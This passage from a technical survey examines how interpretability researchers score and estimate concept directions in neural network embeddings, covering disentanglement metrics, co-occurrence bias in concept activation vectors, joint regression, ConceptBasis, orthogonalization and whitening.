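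MIG is meant to require that exactly one coordinate carries each factor. If two coordinates are exact copies of wall colour, the gap is 0 even though neither contains anything else. MIG can also be high when one coordinate mixes several factors, which is a worse failure for anyone who wants isolated concepts. Suppose wall colour z₁ and size z₂ are each 0 or 1, one coordinate is 2z₁ + z₂, and the other is constant. The first coordinate takes a different value for each of the four combinations, so it determines both factors, the second determines neither, and MIG is a perfect 1. *FAVAE* (2019) reports this problem in trained models. Under strong pressure to compress, all the factor information gathered in one coordinate and MIG rose, so the researchers excluded such cases from their results.

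InfoMEC, from *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, has three scores. The modularity score, InfoM, uses the mutual information between each coordinate and each factor, divided by the factor's entropy. For each coordinate, it divides the largest of these values by their sum. It then averages the results over coordinates and rescales the average to be 0 when every coordinate's values are equal across factors. The compactness score, InfoC, does the same for each factor across coordinates. The explicitness score, InfoE, measures how well a simple predictor recovers the factors.

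InfoM is 0 for the coordinate 2z₁ + z₂, so it detects the case that MIG misses. But InfoM depends only on the relative shares of information a coordinate contains about each factor, not on the amounts. A coordinate that removes 90% of the uncertainty about wall colour and 10% of the uncertainty about size has a modularity of 0.8, the same as one that removes 9% and 1%. InfoMEC discards coordinates that barely vary, but a coordinate can vary a lot and still contain little information about any factor.

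The values also depend on the number of bins used for each coordinate to estimate the mutual information. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 20 bins and 10,000 images for MIG. Gupta, Gao and Tolooshams (2026) found in *Beyond Uniform Local Isometry and Topology* that one β-VAE trained on dSprites had an InfoM of 0.82 with ten bins and 0.71 with 50. For normally distributed factors, the pair c₁ and c₂ has an InfoM of about 0.6 and, with 20 bins, a MIG of about 0.2.

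The FactorVAE score, introduced in *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), relies on being able to hold one factor fixed while sampling from the dataset. *Hyperprior Induced Unsupervised Disentanglement of Latent Representations* (2018) gives the procedure in detail. Each batch contains 200 images that share one value of a chosen factor, such as wall colour, while everything else varies. Each coordinate is divided by its standard deviation over the whole dataset, and the one that then varies least in the batch gets one vote for wall colour. After 800 batches, each coordinate is assigned to the factor for which it has the most votes. The score is the share of new batches in which these assignments correctly predict the fixed factor.

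For the mixed pair, fixing wall colour leaves c₁ with 26% of its usual variance and c₂ with 74%. c₁ therefore varies least in practically every batch, so the guesses are always right and the score is 1. The score depends only on which coordinate varies least, so the size of the gap doesn't affect it. *Relevance Factor VAE* (2019) proposes varying one factor instead and looking for the coordinate that changes most, and reports that this agreed better with visual inspection. This version would still give the mixed pair a perfect score. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) tested many metrics side by side and found that spreading a factor over several coordinates doesn't lower scores of this type either.

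### Cosines between directions

When the factors are unknown, researchers often score separation from the directions alone. The mean absolute cosine is the average absolute value of the cosine between each pair of directions. The root-mean-square overlap is the square root of the average squared cosine, so large overlaps have more weight. If three directions have pairwise cosines of 0, 0 and 0.9, the mean absolute cosine is 0.30 and the root-mean-square overlap is 0.52.

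Neither measure shows that a direction isolates a concept. In n dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between random directions is 1/√n. For an embedding with 4,096 entries that is 0.016, so random vectors score as almost perfectly separated even though they don't represent anything. The embedding's original coordinate axes score even better because they are exactly orthogonal, even if each one mixes several concepts.

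High overlap doesn't show failure either. In the room example, the readout directions that recover wall colour and size exactly have an absolute cosine of 0.6. The two effect directions, which give the mixed pair, have the same absolute cosine, so the measure can't be used to distinguish perfect recovery from mixing.

Averages over pairs can also hide duplicates. With 256 concepts there are 32,640 pairs, so two identical directions raise the mean absolute cosine by only about 0.00003. Pairwise cosines also miss relationships among three or more directions. Three directions in a plane, each 120 degrees from the next, have absolute cosines of 0.5, and so do three edges of a regular tetrahedron that meet at a corner. The three in the plane sum to zero, so no linear method could separate three concepts with these effect directions. Galperin and Köthe detect this by comparing the product of the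 directions' lengths with the volume that the directions span. The two are equal only if all the directions are orthogonal, and the volume is zero if one direction is a linear combination of the others.

### Detection scores

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well one direction detects one concept. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept has a higher dot product with the direction than a randomly chosen image without it. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

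A direction that mixes concepts can still score very well on one of them. For example, c₁ has an AUROC of 0.91 for "wall bluer than average", but it also has an AUROC of 0.74 for "object larger than average", and the first number alone doesn't show this. Testing each direction on every labelled concept is therefore much more informative than testing it only on its own concept.

AUROC is even weaker evidence of separation when concepts are correlated. Suppose that 90% of rooms with blue walls contain a large object, but only 10% of rooms with green walls do. A direction that responds only to object size would have an AUROC of 0.90 for blue walls. If large objects were equally common with both wall colors in the test set, its AUROC would be 0.5.

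### Averages that hide one bad pair

Nearly all these scores average over factors or coordinates, so they can hide a failure to separate two factors. For example, six coordinates recovered from Shapes3D could include four that match their factors exactly and two that are the sum and difference of floor hue and wall hue, which mixes the two colours as thoroughly as possible. Disentanglement would still be 0.87 and MCC 0.90, which a paper could easily present as a success. A table of all 15 pairs would reveal this mixing.

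Gupta and colleagues trained a β-VAE on images that varied only in an object's hue and size. Its InfoM was above 0.95 at most settings, but no single coordinate fully captured hue. The best one removed 67% of the uncertainty about hue, compared with 89% for their own method, which arranges its coordinates so that hue can form a circle. Sweeping the β-VAE's hue coordinate from one end to the other took the object through only part of the colour circle. The β-VAE's InfoC of about 0.6 partly reflected this problem, because hue was split between two coordinates.

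On dSprites, a β-VAE scored 0.82 on InfoM and 0.88 on InfoC over all five factors. When Gupta and colleagues varied only scale and orientation, the only active coordinate followed scale, not orientation. They treat their results for pairs of factors as qualitative because fixing the other factors left just 240 images for this pair and 18 for scale and shape, too few to estimate mutual information reliably. The ambiguity of rotation in dSprites may explain part of the difficulty.

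Some lists of factors also include redundant ones. If a dataset records the width, height and area of a rectangle, an embedding of only width and height loses no information. Joshi and colleagues found that R² and DCI could detect a redundant factor when it depended on one other factor, but none of the scores they tested could do so when it depended on two together. An embedding can therefore score lower for leaving out a factor that the ones it includes already determine.

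### Too many coordinates, too few examples

Embeddings of large models have thousands of coordinates, but there may be only a few hundred labelled examples, so some coordinate will correlate with each factor by chance. Joshi and colleagues show that for m random coordinates and n examples, MCC is roughly √(2 log m / n). With 4,096 coordinates and 300 examples, the formula gives 0.24 for pure noise. Scores in their simulations were higher than the formula predicts, for example 0.83 instead of 0.48, and they attribute the gap to small samples. They recommend distrusting MCC when there is more than one coordinate for every ten examples, and always scoring a random encoder of the same size for comparison.

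Having more coordinates than factors also raises the disentanglement score. Joshi and colleagues mixed five factors linearly into a growing number of coordinates. The score was about 0.42 with one and a half times as many coordinates as factors and about 0.80 with ten times as many, although every coordinate was still a mixture. This matters for methods that return large dictionaries of directions.

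They built these coordinates by formula instead of training encoders, so the failures must come from the scores. However, this doesn't show how often trained networks produce the same patterns. Their analysis also doesn't cover discrete factors, which are the only kind in Shapes3D.

### Which score answers which question

The table gives the value of each score for the mixed pair c₁ and c₂, assuming independent factors.

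| Question | Score | Value for the mixed pair | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the coordinates together contain the factors? | R², informativeness | 1.00 | ignores mixing |
| Is a simple predictor enough? | explicitness | 1.00 | also 1 for noise |
| Does the right coordinate vary least when a factor is fixed? | FactorVAE score | 1.00 | ignores how much it still varies |
| Can one direction detect the concept? | AUROC | 0.91 | test on other concepts too |
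| Does each factor have a coordinate that follows it? | MCC | 0.86 | rises with correlated factors and small samples |
| Does each coordinate carry only one factor? | disentanglement, InfoM | 0.05, about 0.6 | depends on the predictor or the bins |
| Does each factor sit in only one coordinate? | completeness, InfoC, MIG | 0.05, about 0.6, about 0.2 | MIG can be 1 when one coordinate carries everything |
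| Do the directions overlap? | mean absolute cosine | 0.60 | the perfect readouts also have 0.60 |

Disentanglement or InfoM comes closest to measuring how well a concept is isolated, provided that a paper also reports R², the results for each pair of factors and the score of a random encoder. Even then, the evidence shows only how coordinates and factors vary together in one dataset, not that a direction holds everything the embedding contains about its concept or that it still works in new settings. Mueller and colleagues found that high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness did not predict whether steering along a direction would change only its concept.

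## What do labelled examples recover when concepts occur together?

When images are labelled for a concept, the simplest way to estimate the concept's direction is to subtract the average embedding of the images without it from the average embedding of the images with it. This difference of group means requires no training or tuning. It equals the effect direction when the two groups differ only in the concept.

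A linear probe instead predicts the label from the embedding e. It consists of a readout direction w and a constant b, chosen so that w · e + b is high for images with the concept and low for the rest. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights, logistic regression maximises the probability of the observed labels, and a support vector machine finds the boundary with the widest margin.

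Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, gave such weights their best-known use. They called the vector perpendicular to the probe's boundary a concept activation vector, or CAV. To find out whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras, they proceed as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things. Some of their experiments used only 30 pictures, taken from a search engine.
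2. Collect random pictures as counterexamples.
3. Record the embeddings of both sets at one layer and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. Its weight vector is the CAV.
4. For each picture of a zebra, check whether a small step along the CAV raises the network's score for "zebra". The share of pictures for which it does is the TCAV score.
5. Repeat with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

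The last step is needed because any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random ones. It catches meaningless CAVs but not those that mix several concepts. If all the striped examples were photographed on grass, all 500 CAVs could partly represent grass. Kim and colleagues saw something like this when they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to a CAV for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes.

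Step 4 moves the embedding along the CAV, which calls for an effect direction, but step 3 fitted a readout direction. Pahde and colleagues proposed the pattern-CAV to fix this mismatch. They reverse the regression and predict each entry of the embedding from the label. The slope for an entry is its covariance with the label divided by the label's variance, and the slopes together form the pattern-CAV. For a yes-or-no label, if a share p of the images has the concept, the variance is p(1 − p) and the covariance is p(1 − p) times the difference between the group means, so the pattern-CAV is exactly the difference of group means.

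### Why a probe gives weight to noise

A good readout has to amplify the concept and suppress everything else that moves the embedding. The best classifier in Haufe and colleagues' two-class example gave the channel without the signal twice the weight of the other because doing so suppressed noise. The class means differ by (3, 0), which points along the channel with the signal. For normally distributed classes with equal covariance, the best weights are the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix times this difference, which is proportional to (1, 2) here. The two variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30, so noise that raises the first channel tends to lower the second. Adding twice the second channel to the first cancels much of this noise, but it also means that the classifier's weights point in a different direction from the difference of means.

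Pahde and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice. They added timestamps to some melanoma photographs, which taught classifiers to rely on the timestamp, and then retrained the classifiers to ignore the timestamp's direction. In the VGG16 network, the share of the evidence located on the timestamp fell from 0.62 to 0.26 when they used the pattern-CAV, but never below 0.54 when they used any of four kinds of probe weights. In the ResNet18 network, no method made much difference. They still recommend probe weights when the aim is only to detect a concept.

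Noise averages out of the difference of means because it is unrelated to the label. A second concept that appears more often when the first is present is related to the label, so it remains in the difference.

### The bias from co-occurrence

Let z₁ and z₂ be 1 when an image has the first or second concept and 0 otherwise, and let the embedding be a constant c plus z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ plus noise. The average embedding of images with the first concept is

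c + d₁ + P(second | first) d₂,

and the average without it is

c + P(second | not first) d₂.

Subtracting gives

d₁ + [P(second | first) − P(second | not first)] d₂.

Suppose half of all images have the first concept, and the second appears in 80% of those and 20% of the others. The estimate for the first concept is d₁ + 0.6d₂. These numbers are symmetric, so the estimate for the second is d₂ + 0.6d₁. If the true directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the estimates are (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 1). Their dot product is 1.2 and each has a squared length of 1.36, so their cosine is 0.88, although the true cosine is 0. More images would not correct this error, because the formula does not depend on the number of images.

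The bias is usually unequal, with the estimate for the rarer concept containing more of the direction for the common one. Suppose half the people in a set of portraits are men, 40% of the men have beards and none of the women do. Men make up 100% of the people with beards and 37.5% of those without, so the estimate for "beard" contains 1 − 0.375 = 0.625 times the direction for "man". The estimate for "man" contains 0.4 times the direction for "beard".

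Concepts can also be negatively correlated. If every object is red, green or blue with equal probability, a red object is never blue, while half of the objects that aren't red are blue. The estimate for red is therefore the red direction minus half of the blue direction and half of the green direction. Any two of these colour estimates have a cosine of −0.5 even when the true directions are orthogonal. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), a study of image networks, describes the same problem for concepts that exclude each other, such as car and tree. It notes that the covariance with a concept's label isolates that concept's direction only if the concept is independent of the others.

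A probe avoids this bias only when the embedding has no noise. In the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the first entry of a noiseless embedding determines the first label exactly, so a least-squares probe has weights (1, 0) however strongly the concepts are correlated. If each entry also contains independent noise with the same variance as the label, the best weights become proportional to (1, 0.37), because the second entry now helps predict the first label. The probes for the two concepts then have a cosine similarity of 0.65.

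The choice of counterexamples alone can create the bias. Kim and colleagues note that CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, are often far from orthogonal, which they consider natural. If the counterexamples are random pictures, many show no hair, so both CAVs may include a "hair" component. To separate related concepts, they use examples of the other concepts as counterexamples, such as dotted and meshed textures for "striped".

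### The bias in trained networks

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of co-occurrence using Elements, a synthetic dataset of images that each contain several coloured, textured shapes. They trained three networks on three versions of the dataset. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely; in the second, only triangles could be red; and in the third, an object was red if and only if it was a triangle. The CAVs for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first version and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as repeated CAVs for a single concept.

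This led to a wrong explanation. Nicolson and colleagues asked which concepts mattered for detecting striped triangles, where colour is irrelevant by design. In the first version, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers, but in the second, "red" did too. Yet the network detected all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set, which suggests it was not relying on colour. Because each version had its own network, we can't tell from this experiment how much of the similarity came from the fitting and how much from an encoder that had learned to mix the two concepts.

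They also often found negative cosines between concepts that exclude each other, such as colours, and concluded that the network had encoded the fact that a red object is not blue. The calculation for three colours shows that the estimator can also produce a negative cosine. The calculated value of −0.5 doesn't apply directly to their results, because they used classifier weights and images with several objects.

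In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) fitted a pattern-CAV for each of the 40 attributes in CelebA, a dataset of face photographs. Attributes that often occur together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had similar directions, and the cosine similarities between directions largely mirrored the correlations between labels. To counter this, they penalise directions that are not orthogonal.

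Text has the same problem with topics and answer labels. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) took examples of ten concepts and built one dataset in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. Directions based on group means had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic's direction. When used to steer a language model, they got a quality score of 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.565 for directions from data with the natural mix of topics. Removing the topic component by hand raised the score to 0.583, so that component very probably caused the drop.

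In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the confounding variable is the model's answer. The models had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another or follows from it. On contradictions, almost all successes were "contradiction" answers and almost all failures were "entailment" answers. The difference between the average embeddings of successes and failures therefore mostly captures a preference for one answer, though a researcher could easily mistake it for a direction that represents better reasoning.

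### Regressing the embedding on all labels at once

The bias is zero if the second concept is equally common in images with and without the first. A researcher who controls the data can arrange this. With a fixed set of labelled images, the researcher can instead compare only images that match on the second concept. In the earlier example's proportions, ten images would include four with both concepts, one with only the first, one with only the second and four with neither. Among the five images with the second concept, the average embedding of the four that also have the first, minus the embedding of the one that doesn't, is d₁, apart from noise. The same holds for the five images without the second concept, where one has the first concept and four don't.

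Joint regression makes all such comparisons together. Let Y hold the labels, with one row per image and one column per concept, and let Z hold the embeddings, both with their averages subtracted. With n images, the least-squares solution is

B = (YᵀY / n)⁻¹ (YᵀZ / n),

and each row of B estimates one effect direction. The second factor contains the covariances between labels and embeddings, from which Pahde and colleagues build their pattern-CAVs one at a time. The first factor corrects for the covariances among the labels. In the example, the second factor has the rows 0.25d₁ + 0.15d₂ and 0.15d₁ + 0.25d₂. The inverse of the label covariance matrix has 6.25 on its diagonal and −3.75 elsewhere. The first row of B is therefore

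6.25 (0.25d₁ + 0.15d₂) − 3.75 (0.15d₁ + 0.25d₂) = d₁.

Haufe and colleagues' general formula for turning readout weights into patterns also multiplies by the inverse of the factors' covariance matrix. For a single concept, as in a pattern-CAV, that matrix is one number, the label's variance, so dividing by it changes the vector's length but not its direction.

This removes an error that statisticians call omitted-variable bias. In *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues (2026) study this bias in networks that predict an outcome from an image. For example, sex is correlated with alcohol misuse for social reasons, and a network can infer sex from a brain scan, so it may give a higher probability of misuse to any male-looking brain. They prove that if such a network minimises the squared error, it learns the image's true effect plus the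 part of the omitted variable's effect that is predictable from the image. In their simulations, adding more training images did not remove the bias, but including the omitted variable as a control did.

Controlling for a concept also changes what the regression estimates. If the labels include both "tiger" and "animal", joint regression estimates how tigers differ from other animals, because "animal" accounts for what they share. Someone editing an embedding to turn one animal into another needs this difference, but it doesn't capture everything "tiger" implies about an embedding, because it leaves out the features tigers share with other animals.

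### When joint regression fails

Regression can control only for labelled concepts. If a third concept has no label, the estimated direction for the first still contains a multiple of the third's direction, d₃. Among images that match on all the other labelled concepts, this multiple is proportional to how much more often the third concept appears in images with the first concept than in those without it.

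If the label for the second concept is wrong in a random 10% of images, joint regression returns d₁ + 0.28d₂ for the first concept, which is nearly half of the original bias of 0.6. The estimate for the second concept, 0.67d₂, is too short but points in the right direction. Errors in one concept's labels therefore bias the estimated directions of the concepts that occur with it.

When two labels are strongly correlated, few images break the usual pattern, and those are the images that provide information about d₁. If the correlation is ρ, the variance of each estimate is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without correlation, which is 1.6 times at ρ = 0.6, about 10 times at 0.95 and about 50 times at 0.99. Pfeuffer and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor for their networks, where ρ is the highest possible correlation between a function of the image and a function of the control variable.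 In the third version of Elements, "red" and "triangle" have identical labels, so ordinary regression has no unique answer. Ridge regression returns one, but it gives both concepts the same direction, proportional to d₁ + d₂. Labels for a full set of exclusive options, such as red, green and blue, always sum to 1, so they allow estimates of the differences between colours but not of each colour's own effect.

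The effects of two concepts may not add. Suppose that the embeddings of images with both concepts also shift by an extra vector d₁₂. The true effect of the first concept is then d₁ when the second is absent and d₁ + d₁₂ when it is present. In the ten-image example, joint regression returns d₁ + 0.5d₁₂, which is wrong in both cases. It returns the same vector when the concepts are uncorrelated and each appears in half of the images. A researcher can add a column to the regression for each pair of concepts, but hundreds of concepts form tens of thousands of pairs.

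### ConceptBasis

Zhou and Gerych's method, ConceptBasis, uses joint regression to estimate directions for 256 concepts in photographs from THINGS, and also trains a small network to separate those directions. They split the 1,854 object classes into 1,298 for training, 278 for development and 278 for testing, so every test object came from a class not used in training.

Zhou and Gerych used the language model Gemma 4 to produce the labels. It first listed visible properties of each of the 18,211 training images, giving 1,349 distinct phrases. Zhou and Gerych discarded rare phrases and merged those that applied to the same classes, such as "fuzzy", "furry" and "hairy". They then kept the 256 most common groups, skipping four that nearly duplicated a concept already on the list. This reduces the problem of labels that coincide.

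The first pass had produced about eight properties per image and left out many that applied. Regression would have treated every omitted property as absent. In a second pass, Gemma therefore labelled every image yes or no for every concept, and the average number of positive labels rose to 22.5. Gemma also received the object's name, so some labels may reflect what is typical of the object rather than what is visible. Zhou and Gerych acknowledge that labels made this way may contain errors. Gemma labelled the test images too, so the tests can't reveal mistakes it makes consistently.

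The embeddings come from SigLIP 2, an encoder trained to match images with captions. Zhou and Gerych left the encoder unchanged and trained two small networks, called adapters, on its embeddings, one for images and one for captions. Each adapter turns an embedding of 1,536 numbers into one of 256. Most of the training teaches the adapters to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. Once per pass through the data, Zhou and Gerych also estimated all the concept directions by ridge regression and adjusted the adapters to reduce the squared cosines between those directions.

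The ridge regression adds 0.01 to each label's variance before inverting the covariance matrix. This stabilises the estimates but leaves some of the bias, especially for rare concepts. For two concepts with a correlation of 0.6, about a sixth of the bias would remain if each had the average prevalence of about 9%, and more than 40% would remain if each appeared in only 2% of images.

The main test is whether directions can be added together. For each test object, Zhou and Gerych pick ten of its concepts at random and rank 278 images by the sum of their coordinates for those ten. The score is the share of trials in which the right image is among the top five. Guessing would score 0.018. The table shows averages over five training runs.

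| Training of the adapters | Estimator of the directions | Overlap (root mean square) | Ten-concept retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions only | group means | 0.171 | 0.572 |
| Captions, and group-mean directions pushed apart | group means | 0.124 | 0.620 |
| ConceptBasis | joint regression | 0.057 | 0.728 |
| Captions only | joint regression | 0.111 | 0.575 |
| Captions only | joint regression, then made exactly orthogonal | 0 | 0.657 |
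| Captions, and group-mean directions pushed apart | joint regression | 0.109 | 0.518 |
| Captions, and retrieval by summed concepts | joint regression | 0.104 | 0.822 |

Separating the directions did not harm ordinary matching of images and captions, which stayed at 0.967 or 0.968 under all four kinds of training.

With adapters trained only on captions, correcting the co-occurrence bias by joint regression removed about a third of the overlap between directions but barely changed the retrieval score, from 0.572 to 0.575. Zhou and Gerych then replaced these directions with the closest exactly orthogonal set, leaving the embeddings unchanged. This raised the score to 0.657, about half of ConceptBasis's gain. The rest required changing the embeddings. ConceptBasis therefore mainly builds a new embedding with well-separated concepts, and its overlap of 0.057 does not describe the directions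 in SigLIP 2.

The adapters in the second row of the table reduce the overlap between group-mean directions, which are the wrong directions to push apart, and this harmed retrieval. When Zhou and Gerych estimated directions from the same adapters by joint regression, retrieval fell to 0.518, below the 0.575 without such training. The two-concept example suggests why. To make d₁ + 0.6d₂ and d₂ + 0.6d₁ orthogonal, an adapter has to give the true effects, d₁ and d₂, a cosine of −0.88. However, the penalty on overlap had a weight of 8 for group means and 1,024 for ConceptBasis, so the choice of estimator may not explain the whole difference between the two.

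The last row shows that low overlap isn't necessary for good retrieval. Adapters trained directly to find images from summed concepts scored 0.822, with almost twice the overlap of ConceptBasis.

Group means were still the best at detecting concepts. Zhou and Gerych measured how well each coordinate detects its own concept in 3,982 test images, using the 174 concepts that also appear in the vocabulary of an earlier method, SpLiCE. The average AUROC was 0.907 for group means with adapters trained only on captions and 0.868 for ConceptBasis. The bias would lead us to expect this, because a direction for "beard" that includes "man" detects beards better as long as new pictures have the same correlation. The two results also come from different adapters, so part of the gap may be due to reshaping the embedding.

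SpLiCE scored only 0.536. It needs no labels or training, and writes an embedding from a different encoder, OpenCLIP, as a weighted sum of a few vectors that each represent a word. For a picture of a tiger, the sum included "tiger" and "wildlife", but "animal" had a coefficient of zero. On average, the coefficient for a concept's own name was zero in 92.7% of the images that had the concept, and for 41 of the 174 concepts it was zero in all of them. Ties count as half in an AUROC, so a method with that many zeros can't score above about 0.54. SpLiCE's low score therefore comes almost entirely from these zeros, and is not evidence that its vectors point in the wrong directions.

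## Does making the directions orthogonal separate the concepts?

Directions fitted to labelled examples are too similar when their concepts occur together. A popular remedy is to make every pair of directions orthogonal.

Moving an embedding along one of two orthogonal directions leaves its dot product with the other unchanged. If the true effect directions are orthogonal, one direction per concept is therefore enough for both reading and steering. Embeddings usually have enough dimensions for this, since a 512-dimensional embedding space can hold 512 mutually orthogonal directions and most studies look for far fewer concepts.

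A researcher can make any set of estimated directions orthogonal, but this doesn't affect how the encoder moves the embedding when a concept changes.

### Eighteen degrees in the wrong direction

In the room embedding, the effect directions for wall colour and object size are d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Their cosine is 0.6, which is an angle of about 53 degrees. Suppose a method has found both exactly. The smallest change that makes them orthogonal turns each about 18 degrees away from the other, giving

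q₁ = (0.95, −0.32) and q₂ = (0.32, 0.95).

Projecting the embedding onto q₁ gives 0.95z₁ + 0.32z₂, which weights size a third as much as wall colour. This is better than projecting onto d₁, which weights size 0.6 times as much, but projecting onto w₁ = (1, −0.75), the readout direction from the inverse matrix, removes size entirely. Orthogonalizing also makes steering worse, since adding d₁ changes only the wall colour, while adding q₁ raises wall colour by 1.19 and lowers size by 0.40.

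A paper that scored these directions by their cosines would report a perfect result. The disentanglement score, however, rises only from 0.05 to 0.19.

No orthogonal pair could read both concepts cleanly, because the two perfect readouts have a cosine of −0.6 with each other.

### A penalty on overlapping CAVs

Erogullari and colleagues add orthogonality to the fitting of concept activation vectors. Let C be a matrix with one CAV per row, each of length 1, so that CCᵀ contains the cosines between them. They minimise

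L_CAV + α‖CCᵀ − I‖²,

where L_CAV is the squared error that defines pattern-CAVs, I is the identity matrix, and the double bars stand for the sum of the squared entries. For two CAVs with a cosine of 0.6, the penalty is 2 × 0.36 = 0.72. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary pattern-CAVs, and a very large α gives directions that are orthogonal but otherwise arbitrary. A targeted version multiplies the entries for chosen pairs by β before squaring. With β = 100, the overlap between "beard" and "necktie" can count 10,000 times as much as the overlap between other pairs.

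They tested the penalty on two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, trained either to recognise blond hair in CelebA or to classify the cartoon birds of FunnyBirds. They made beaks and tails correlate in the bird images by pairing each type of beak with one particular tail 70% of the time. Starting from pattern-CAVs, they continued fitting with the penalty for 300 passes. The directions became almost or completely orthogonal in all four cases. In most of them, the average AUROC rose a little, then declined and settled slightly below its peak. The effect varied by concept. In VGG16 on CelebA, "pale skin" became easier to detect and "young" became harder.

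They also varied α over 20 orders of magnitude, starting from random directions. Values between 0.0001 and 1 gave orthogonal CAVs without reducing the AUROC, but much larger values reduced it drastically.

The orthogonality and AUROC results don't show that the concepts are separate. The directions are orthogonal because the penalty favors orthogonality, and each AUROC measures only how well a direction detects its own concept. Erogullari and colleagues' two steering experiments are better evidence.

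One experiment used a diffusion autoencoder, which encodes a face and can redraw it from an edited embedding. Moving the embedding along the pattern-CAV for "necktie" added a tie but also moustaches and glasses. Moving it along the orthogonalised CAV added the tie and changed the rest of the face much less. The evidence is a set of example pictures, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

In the other, more controlled experiment, they put a timestamp on 40% of the pictures of blond people and 0.5% of the others, and VGG16 learned to use it as a shortcut. They also put a white box on 50% of the timestamped pictures and 10% of the rest. Then they removed the timestamp's direction from the embeddings as the network ran. When they used the pattern-CAV as that direction, accuracy improved slightly on test pictures that all had timestamps but fell considerably on clean pictures. When they used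 the orthogonalised CAV, the network did well on both.

The co-occurrence formula from the previous section explains much of this. The pattern-CAV for the timestamp includes 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 times the effect of the box. It also includes part of the effect of blond hair, because blond people had the timestamp 80 times as often. Removing this direction therefore removed evidence the classifier needed. There is no obvious reason for a timestamp and hair colour to share a direction, so the orthogonality assumption was probably close to correct here. But the comparison was only with pattern-CAVs. Joint regression, which corrects the same bias without assuming anything about angles, might have done as well.

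Orthogonality is a much less plausible assumption for the full set of 40 CelebA attributes, which includes both "goatee" and "no beard". An edit that adds a goatee should also lower the score for "no beard", but it leaves that score unchanged if the two directions are orthogonal.

### Whitening the embedding

Instead of adjusting the directions, a researcher can change the space they lie in. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes the entries of an embedding uncorrelated and gives each a variance of 1. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, built it into image classifiers in place of an existing normalisation layer. Their layer works as follows:

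1. Subtract the average embedding and multiply by a matrix W for which WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings.
2. Rotate the result so that example pictures of each chosen concept score as high as possible on that concept's own axis. Whitened data stay white under any rotation.
3. Train the whole network on its usual task through this layer, and update the rotation every 20 batches.

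Adding whitening to networks already trained to recognise scenes took only one more pass through the data. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original in all four architectures. In a test with seven concepts, the average cosine between embeddings of pictures of different concepts was about 0.74 in the ordinary network and 0.05 with whitening. The average was still about 0.74 when the ordinary network was also trained to classify the concepts. These are cosines between embeddings, not between effect directions.

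The effect directions after whitening depend on how the factors correlate. If the factors have unit variance and correlation matrix R, then Σ = DRDᵀ. Whitening turns the effect directions into the columns of WD, and the dot products between those columns are

DᵀWᵀWD = DᵀΣ⁻¹D = R⁻¹.

When the factors are uncorrelated, R is the identity matrix, so the whitened effect directions are orthogonal however much they overlapped before whitening. A rotation can then recover every factor. When there are two factors with correlation ρ, however, the cosine between their whitened effect directions is −ρ.

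If two concepts have orthogonal effects and a correlation of 0.6, their directions would have a cosine of −0.6 after whitening. Fitting orthogonal axes to these directions as evenly as possible gives coordinates proportional to z₁ − z₂/3 and z₂ − z₁/3, where z₁ and z₂ are the concepts' values. Some mixing is unavoidable because whitened coordinates are uncorrelated, so they can't equal two correlated concepts.

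This calculation treats the encoder as fixed, but Chen and colleagues also train the layers before the whitening, so those layers can adapt. They still acknowledge the problem, saying that full decorrelation may be too strong a requirement for concepts such as "airplane" and "sky". They suggest giving related concepts a shared group of axes and requiring only that different groups be uncorrelated.

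### Methods that only rotate

A rotation preserves every length and angle, so it can fix coordinates that mix concepts but not effect directions that overlap. If the effect directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), rotating the space by 45 degrees puts each on its own axis. If the cosine between them is 0.6, no rotation can do this, because the axes are at right angles. The most even compromise again leaves a third of the other concept in each coordinate. The same limit applies to principal component analysis, which chooses its rotation by variance.

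*Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method of this type called CEDAR. It subtracts the average embedding, rotates the result, keeps only the k largest coordinates, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. It starts with all coordinates and gradually reduces k to about ten, so the rotation has to concentrate each image's embedding in a few coordinates. CEDAR then names each axis after the word whose embedding is closest to it.

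On embeddings from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and captions, CEDAR needed an average of 11.5 active coordinates to explain 75% of the variance. The best sparse autoencoder needed only 4.2, but it had eight times as many units in total. In a small study with 23 participants and eight images, people preferred CEDAR's lists of concepts to those from a different sparse autoencoder.

Kubaty and colleagues argue that their results support the idea that much apparent entanglement comes from a poor choice of axes. That may be right about mixed coordinates, but they didn't compare the axes with known factors, and neither accurate reconstruction nor a preferred list of words shows that an axis isolates one concept. For example, the axis they label "lure" responds to caught fish and to anglers with their equipment, so it seems to represent fishing in general. They acknowledge that using only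 rotations is a limitation and suggest trying other invertible maps.

### Choosing the geometry in which concepts are orthogonal

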